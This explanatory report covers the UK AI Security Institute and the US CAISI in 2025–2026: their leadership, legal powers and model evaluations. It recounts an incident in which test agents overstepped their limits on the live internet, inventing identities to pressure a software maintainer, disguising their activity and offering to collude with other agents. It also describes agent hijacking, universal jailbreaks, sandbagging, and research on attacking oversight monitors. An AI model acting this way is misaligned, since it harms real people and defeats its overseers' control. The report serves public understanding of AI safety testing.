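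| August 2026 | Henry de Zoete replaces Beaumont, and Nate Burnikell becomes chief strategy officer |
| September 2026 | The government appoints Leung vice-chair; she leaves her two full-time posts at the end of the month |

Beaumont's appointment as interim director is the change most likely to have resulted from the refocusing. He had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said his appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* called it a step towards security and defence "and away from safety".

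Ilott's promotion created the vacancy. Appointing an intelligence official fits what Kyle had announced in Munich, but it doesn't imply a move "away from safety". Beaumont, GCHQ's former AI chief, was well qualified to lead tests of hacking abilities, which the institute had run from the start. In his first public statement, he talked about anticipating threats and resisting "false certainty" over several decades. He returned to GCHQ after only about a year.

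His successor, de Zoete, is a technology entrepreneur and long-serving government adviser who, according to UKTN, played a key role in setting up the institute. In autumn 2026, people from the institute's earliest days held many of the government's senior AI posts, with de Zoete as director, Ilott at the AI Taskforce and Leung as vice-chair. Hogarth was still the institute's chair in May.

The institute lost technical leadership when Leung left her full-time jobs. She had led its technical work, and since August 2025 she had also reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances, and there is no evidence connecting her decision with the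 refocusing. She became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

### Should the UK institute have legal powers?

In November 2024, Ilott and Leung expected the institute to be put into law. A modest law could establish it so that ministers could not close it without Parliament's consent. A stronger one could give staff a right to obtain models for testing, or give someone the power to delay a model's release.

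By July 2025 ministers were instead stressing that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Kyle's junior minister Feryal Clark gave that answer when an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give the institute statutory powers. Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October, when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions.

Under regulation at the point of use, a medical regulator checks a diagnostic tool, for example, and a financial regulator checks software that approves loans. This works well for harms that arise in a particular trade, but poorly for a general-purpose model that can help someone attack a computer network. The model has that ability before anyone puts it to a particular use, and an attacker won't seek a regulator's approval.

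The fading of the legal plan is the British change most strongly linked to the refocusing, though the evidence for the link is circumstantial. Both happened in the first half of 2025 under the same minister, and anonymous Labour sources had said that ministers were delaying the AI bill to please Washington. But a government that wanted economic growth might have avoided new duties for AI companies even if it had not renamed the institute.

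The case for giving the institute power over model launches grew stronger in 2026. In a House of Lords exchange on AI and national security in June, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch.

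That example is less damning than it sounds, because the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would have stopped all of them. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his staff find and report back. Anyone with the power to delay a release would need a standard for how hard a model must be to jailbreak, and nobody has agreed on one.

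In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute's main work depends on access to models, and it lost that access even though no company had refused to cooperate by its own choice. Access resumed after 17 days.

A British law would probably have prevented this only in part. A Commons committee noted in November that firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction, develop most of the advanced models. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but an American company caught between that law and a request from the US president might launch later in Britain, and the institute would have to wait just as long. A legal right of access would be much more useful against a company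 that was merely reluctant.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their use. It praises the institute's work but notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. It also says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. This suggests giving the institute a right to examine models and leaving ministers to decide what to do about the results. Researchers would then not have to become regulators, which matters if companies talk more freely to people who cannot punish them.

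A day before the committee published its report, Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommended that the institute depend less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and do more research, for example on verifying what AI agents have done. Some other countries' institutes already use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. These are sensible ways to stay useful during a dispute with Washington, but none would show the government what an unreleased model can do, which was the reason for creating the institute.

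Ministers have shifted their position slightly. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the Cabinet Office announced in a press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), that the government would consider stronger protections through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill regime, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. None of the release's four headline measures would give the institute a right to obtain models.

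In his evidence on 30 November, Burnham offered four principles for AI as the start of a conversation before the G20 presidency. One was independent verification, because he wanted outside experts to check whether developers were managing their risks. He suggested that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. They would need either the company's permission or a law to give them access.

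## What frontier-risk work has the UK institute done since?

On 11 March 2025, less than four weeks after Kyle renamed it, the UK institute published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. Kyle's department had left loss of control out of its press release announcing the new name, so this was an early sign that staff had not dropped the subject. On 6 May the institute published a research agenda with its priorities and the risks it considered most pressing.

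Both posts are on the institute's blog, where it calls itself AISI. It published 72 posts there between the renaming and 26 October 2026, compared with 23 in the year before the renaming. Sorting the posts by main subject gives a rough test of the promise that the institute's work "won't change".

| Main subject | Year before the renaming | March 2025 to October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 17 | Grew most |
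| Cyber | 1 | 9, all in 2026 | Grew |
| Chemistry and biology | 1 | 2, both in October 2026 | Quiet for most of the period |
| Criminal misuse | 0 | 3 | New, but small |
| Societal effects | 2 | 9 | Continued, without bias |

Most of the other posts are about safeguards, testing methods, free software and partnerships. The count gives a short notice the same weight as a long study, and some posts could go in two rows. It also excludes anything the institute shares only with governments and companies. Still, loss of control gained the most, which a reader of the February press release would not have expected.

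By the end of 2025, the institute's leadership had begun to say that its work had changed. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which he thought the new name reflected. He had joined only a few months earlier, so he was probably repeating how colleagues saw the change. His account still fits poorly with Hogarth's claim that the focus had been on security from the start.

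### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI kept most of its test results private until December 2025, when the *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of them. By then the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems. It concentrated on language models released between 2022 and October 2025, and sorted the work into cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and societal impacts. The list still includes all four areas that DSIT had set for early testing in 2023.

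Staff tested models with automatically marked question sets, long written tasks, and trials that compared people who had a model's help with people who did not. They also had models act as agents on simulated networks and asked human experts to attack the models' safeguards. They usually ran each task ten times per model. The trend lines follow the best model available at each date, so they don't represent a typical product.

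| Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Score on biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Success on simplified self-replication tests | 5% (2023) | 60% |

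In their report, staff estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. They treated eight months as an upper bound and warned that their tests might underestimate what models could do. Five months later, they wrote on the institute's blog that the doubling had become faster and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trends.

The self-replication figure needs the most care because the tests were simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, and staff told the models to attempt them. Staff also found that models could sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately underperform in a test, when prompted to. At the time, they had no evidence of a model self-replicating or sandbagging without being asked.

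### Cyber

The institute's tests of hacking ability quickly became obsolete in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, so staff built "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can chain dozens of steps across many machines, as a real intruder must. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The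 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 7% to 65%. But a single success is enough to show that a model has the ability. Staff concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. The simulated company had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment itself.

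On 16 April, within days of the result, ministers cited the institute's findings on Mythos in an open letter to business leaders about the cyber risks of new models, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). This is close to what DSIT intended in 2023 when it asked the institute to "minimise surprise".

By July four closed models had completed the same attack, the best of them in seven attempts out of ten. NIST reported this in an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, that it carried out jointly with the institute. The institute had also compared two other open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 got as far through the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. Across its cyber tests, the institute put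 the two open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This matters because a developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The tests are also the best public evidence that staff have followed Kyle's instruction to examine models from anywhere, open or closed.

In the April evaluation, staff promised harder tests with better defences. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. Unlike in The Last Ones, staff planted no weakness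 for a model to find. They gave the models a connection to the network but no login details. Each model's only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

The results appeared on 1 December 2026 in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built their own tools, which staff had not seen in earlier simulations. De Zoete, the institute's director, wrote on X that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

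How far does this carry over to real companies? Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the institute's many caveats:

- Staff had switched off the models' own safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack.
- One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
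- The network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.
- An error in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than staff had intended.

The router error complicates the results most. It let a model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so the test doesn't show how the network would have held up as designed. But real administrators make such mistakes too, and a model that finds them unaided is dangerous to their employers. Staff concluded that the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability.

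There are also signs of a change outside the laboratory. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

### Chemistry, biology and safeguards

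Less has been published on chemical and biological weapons, and most of it is in the Trends Report. To measure knowledge, staff wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. In biology, the best models beat the experts' score by up to 60%, which gives a score of about 61% (0.38 × 1.6).

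UK AISI also studied whether models give practical help, since making a weapon takes more than answers to questions. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if a fifth of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have. Staff confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols could work. Models were also up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

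The models could find the pieces of DNA needed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they often failed to put the pieces together in the right order. Even with a feasible protocol, someone would still need the equipment and skill to carry it out.

For about 20 months after the renaming, no post on the institute's blog was mainly about chemistry or biology. Then it published two on 26 October 2026. In one, staff tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous data before training. The method worked and largely preserved the models' other abilities, but further training by a user could undo it. In the other, staff tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

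The long silence is probably due more to secrecy than to neglect. The institute had withheld the biology results of its joint tests with the US in 2024, and the Trends Report is evidence that testing continued. In his review of 2025, Beaumont also mentioned that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on their biosecurity safeguards had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

Safeguards have improved, though unevenly, and they seem to slow attackers down without stopping them. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. But in February 2026 staff announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many different requests) even against the best-defended models.

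### Criminal misuse

Kyle's new criminal misuse team has published little. In mid-2025 the institute described how it would track criminals' use of AI. That December it set out its approach to AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which relies on working with other parts of government and outside experts. In early 2026 it published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

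The framework is the only one of the three with a method for producing measurements, and the Trends Report has no chapter on crime. An international testing exercise in July 2025 also covered fraud. A partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, may help as well, because imitated voices are useful to fraudsters. The institute described that project more broadly, as research on the security and societal implications of voice AI.

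Some of the team's work is presumably confidential, since it involves the Home Office and illegal images. But the Munich announcement made crime the most visible new part of the institute's job, and outsiders have almost no way to tell from the published work whether the team has achieved anything.

### Loss of control and alignment

Since the renaming, the institute has published research on AI control and on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The first paper, published in April 2025, was on how to evaluate control measures for AI agents. RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself, followed within weeks.

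Several later projects were about catching models that misbehave. In one, staff tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an "auditing game", in which investigators have to work out which models are hiding their abilities. In another, they tested monitoring systems meant to spot sabotage by AI coding agents. They also released ControlArena, free software that lets other researchers run AI control experiments in a consistent way. By July 2026 an institute team was attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally, to find out what a hostile model could do without being detected.

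The institute also tests the alignment of particular models. In November 2025 it reported on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early, unreleased version of Opus 4.5. In April 2026 staff updated the method and examined whether models would sabotage AI safety research. This is a sensible task to test because AI companies increasingly use models to do research, and a model that quietly spoiled safety experiments could make its successors look safer than they are. Such tests have an inherent weakness, because a model that recognises one may behave well only while being tested. Staff had found that same month that an agent they ran in an isolated environment could still learn a lot about its surroundings, including the institute's name and who one of its operators was.

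In May 2026, AISI published a report on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. Its later *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's tests now show several of the properties that make monitoring possible getting weaker.

The institute also pays for outside research, mainly through the Alignment Project, a fund it runs with a coalition of partners. In February 2026 the fund announced its first 60 projects and said new partners had brought its total to £27 million. It did not specify whether all of that money would go to those projects.

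The institute's biggest grant programme since the renaming is for research on alignment. By comparison, an earlier scheme funded work on "systemic" AI safety, which is about making society more resilient to AI. The institute opened that scheme in October 2024, offering grants of up to £200,000, and named 20 winners in April 2025, so the awards totalled at most £4 million. Partners supply part of the alignment programme's funding, so comparing the two totals overstates the institute's own spending on alignment.

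### The July 2026 incident

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken harmful action against real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

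In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent harmful files and messages to real people, and it left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

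This went on from 25 to 28 July, when the security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour. They found no evidence that the tests had caused harm in the outside world, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates poorly predict how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents picked up where others had left off. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing". In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that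 the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

Staff also could not establish when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional exercise. Either possibility is troubling because the people were real.

The institute accepted part of the blame. Staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. They had reason to revisit it, because on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, the institute had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

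AISI announced several changes:

- Staff must now justify giving a test access to the internet, which they had previously granted by default in this kind of test.
- New network controls will limit what agents can reach.
- Monitoring will run during a test and will be able to block an action as it happens.
- Test designers should assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and should check that each task has a solution within the rules.

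The institute also began auditing its past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In October it reported on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

The institute has no model to sell and the disclosure exposed its own mistakes, so it is hard to see the incident as a publicity stunt. Some commentators had wondered whether similar incidents were meant to promote developers' new tools, according to Pinsent Masons. Institute staff then turned the incident into a test, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

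Eight months earlier, the Trends Report had said that models could perform some of the steps towards escaping control but showed no sign of attempting self-replication or sandbagging on their own initiative. The agents in July did neither, and they did not try to break out of their isolated environment. But they did deceive people without anyone telling them to, in pursuit of a goal that staff had set. Such a case makes misuse harder to separate from loss of control, since a criminal who gave a model an ordinary hacking task could also set off an unplanned campaign against strangers.

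### Societal effects

The institute continued its research on society after Kyle excluded bias from its work. Its largest published study, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, used experiments with more than 76,000 people to examine what makes conversational AI persuasive. Three months earlier, the institute had published a study of whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, a subject close to the disinformation and effects on democracy that DSIT had listed in 2023.

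Other work has covered people's dependence on AI and how honest AI systems are with users. More than one in three people in the UK have turned to AI for company or emotional support, according to the Trends Report. In April 2026 staff found that the phrasing of a question affects how readily a model tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). In June they released a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. They have also run a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity at work, and analysed 177,000 tools used by AI agents to find out what people use agents for.

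None of the blog's summaries since the renaming mentions bias or discrimination. The institute had done a small amount of work on these topics and now none is visible, which makes this the clearest reduction. The remaining societal research follows the plan staff described in February 2024 to concentrate on AI's effects on people's minds and beliefs. Kyle's announcement made that choice official and ruled out the alternative, but it did not reduce societal research as a whole.

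### Partnerships with companies

Some of this work now depends on the companies whose models the institute tests. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk abilities, testing safeguards and researching societal resilience. A December 2025 research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications. Its topics include monitoring models' written reasoning, the emotional side of people's relationships with AI, and AI's effects on the economy. Beaumont wrote that the government's broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute.

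These partnerships give researchers data they could not get otherwise. They also mean that staff may publish with a company one month and judge its product the next, the kind of closeness Khlaaf warned about when Kyle announced the agreement with Anthropic. The institute's published results don't suggest that it has been lenient with its partners. It named Anthropic's model as the main offender in the July incident and reported unflattering results for OpenAI's in September. Outsiders cannot check whether it has withheld anything worse.

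AI companies still give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The White House's request to hold back new models came the same month. The institute had early access again by 10 November, when its staff began testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

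### The letter to the prime minister

De Zoete and Burnikell gave the institute's most recent account of the risks in their letter to Burnham of 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

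That article also attributes to the letter the statement that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that these were Burnham's own words. The institute's leaders had been more cautious than the prime minister, making no forecast of when, or whether, recursive self-improvement would happen.

They hedged their central warning, that AI might outpace people's ability to control it, in the same way. That warning rests partly on the institute's own evidence from its tests of autonomy, its work on monitoring and the July incident. The claim about AI speeding up its own development depends more on what happens inside the companies, and the institute sees only what they choose to share.

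## What frontier-risk work has the US center done since?

The US center tests models from many of the same companies as the UK institute, but it has published almost nothing about them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, some on models not yet available to the public. All the assessments it has published since June 2025 are of Chinese models.

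### Chinese models

Lutnick's six tasks and the AI Action Plan both required the center to study adversaries' AI. By the end of July 2026, it had published four assessments alone and one, of Kimi K3, jointly with the UK institute.

| Published | Model | Main finding on ability | Also covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every test | Cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption |
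| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | Censorship, adoption |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the US frontier | Cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Level with a US model six months older | Hijacking, safeguards |

The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, was the most openly competitive. In it, Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Staff had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. They also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such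 instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The center also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, and that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

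Lutnick presented these findings as a single verdict, which they don't support. A higher running cost makes a model a worse product, but not a more dangerous one. A low score on hacking tasks is a weakness in a competition between countries, but it is reassuring to anyone worried about what criminals could do with the model.

The center's later findings suited Lutnick's message less well. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The center's mandate includes defending American technology abroad, so publishing this result is some evidence that its staff report what they measure.

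### How the center measures a gap in months

The V4 Pro assessment put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. Staff got this figure with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which uses one set of exam results to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

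p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

On the scale staff used for the results, an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. The American model closest to V4 Pro in ability was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

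DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The center's estimate is more credible, because staff chose their benchmarks before seeing any results and included two that were not public, which developers are less likely to have trained on. But a single figure for overall ability can hide large differences between subjects, and a model may be closer to the frontier in hacking than it is overall.

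### The GLM-5.2 assessment

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber. CAISI staff thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

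The center's staff downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran it on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They compared it mainly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the tests of ability, they used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards (the filters a company adds around a model), so that refusals would not lower the scores.

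| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | No score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
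| Science olympiad problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test is now too easy to separate the models. The widest gaps are in hacking and on PortBench, a private test the center wrote. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6.

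ExploitBench is the test most relevant to national security. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Attackers do similar work when a company publishes a security update that some customers are slow to install.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than the DeepSeek models did in 2025. Staff hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks for each case, but never hijacked the model. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

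In the cyber tests, GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how staff made the request. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when staff used a public jailbreak, but it never refused when they had it work as an agent on ten of the ExploitBench tasks. Building an attack is more useful to a criminal than most chat answers, but defenders also build attacks to find out which flaws matter, so refusing would not always be right. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Staff did not check whether the answers were accurate, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted against it.

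The comparison of safeguards has two limits. Staff tested the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models without any filters, since that is how people would use each of them. This is realistic, but it compares a finished product with a bare model. Also, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so staff described their results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse such a model.

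The center still combined security with competitiveness, but less prominently than in 2025. It described Z.ai's flotation in Hong Kong, its 2025 revenue of $105 million and the rise in its market value from $7 billion to $65 billion, none of which bears on whether the model is dangerous. The number of months by which the model trails American ones is relevant to both security and competitiveness. A White House official can use it to measure America's lead, and a hospital's security team can use it to estimate how soon anyone will be able to download an ability that only a few closed models have today.

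### American models

These reports are also the best public source for the center's tests of American models, which they include for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at building attacks on browser flaws, but staff did not include it in the part on how well models' safeguards work.

On 5 May 2026 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover the following:

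- Staff can evaluate models before public release, and go on assessing them afterwards.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes.
- The companies and the center will share information and do research together.

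Developers also often give the center versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. This lets the center test for abilities that refusals could hide but that someone could still use after jailbreaking the model.

The agreements extended an arrangement that began with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center has since renegotiated those two companies' agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST tied the 2024 agreements to Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments to his administration, but in 2026 it cited Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan instead.

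The core terms are much the same as in the 2024 agreements, which also gave the center access to models before and after release. The new agreements also refer to classified testing, which goes beyond Lutnick's instruction to lead "unclassified" evaluations. They confirm that the center will still examine models before release, which Lutnick had left unclear.

The new agreements expanded coverage from two developers to five, which was a bigger change than the shift in White House policy. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) overstated that shift when it called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's approach of fast innovation without guardrails. The White House had already asked for tests of frontier models in July 2025, and the agreements gave the center no way to stop a release.

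Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work with the center on "adversarial assessments", which look for unexpected behaviour, routes to misuse and ways that a system can fail. Microsoft and the center will build shared datasets and procedures so that others can repeat the tests. Microsoft's partnership with the UK institute also includes research on how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. The US partnership does not include this research, which fits the center's narrower mandate.

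NIST reported a total of more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models or give any results. In late 2024, the two institutes had published joint reports on Claude and o1 within weeks of each launch. The center has published nothing similar on an American model since June 2025. Detailing a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and a company may share less if it expects publicity. But the UK institute tests models from some of the same companies, and it has published scores, costs and caveats for named OpenAI and Anthropic models.

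Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the section about the agreements from its website that same month, without explanation.

### The halt in published assessments

In June 2026 the administration reportedly ordered the center to stop publishing the results of its frontier-model tests. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about the reports on 26 June. He cited a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June that linked the White House's tighter control of the center to national security concerns (Budd, 2026).

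A week before that article, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security. According to Budd, the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Budd did not mention a role for the center in this process.

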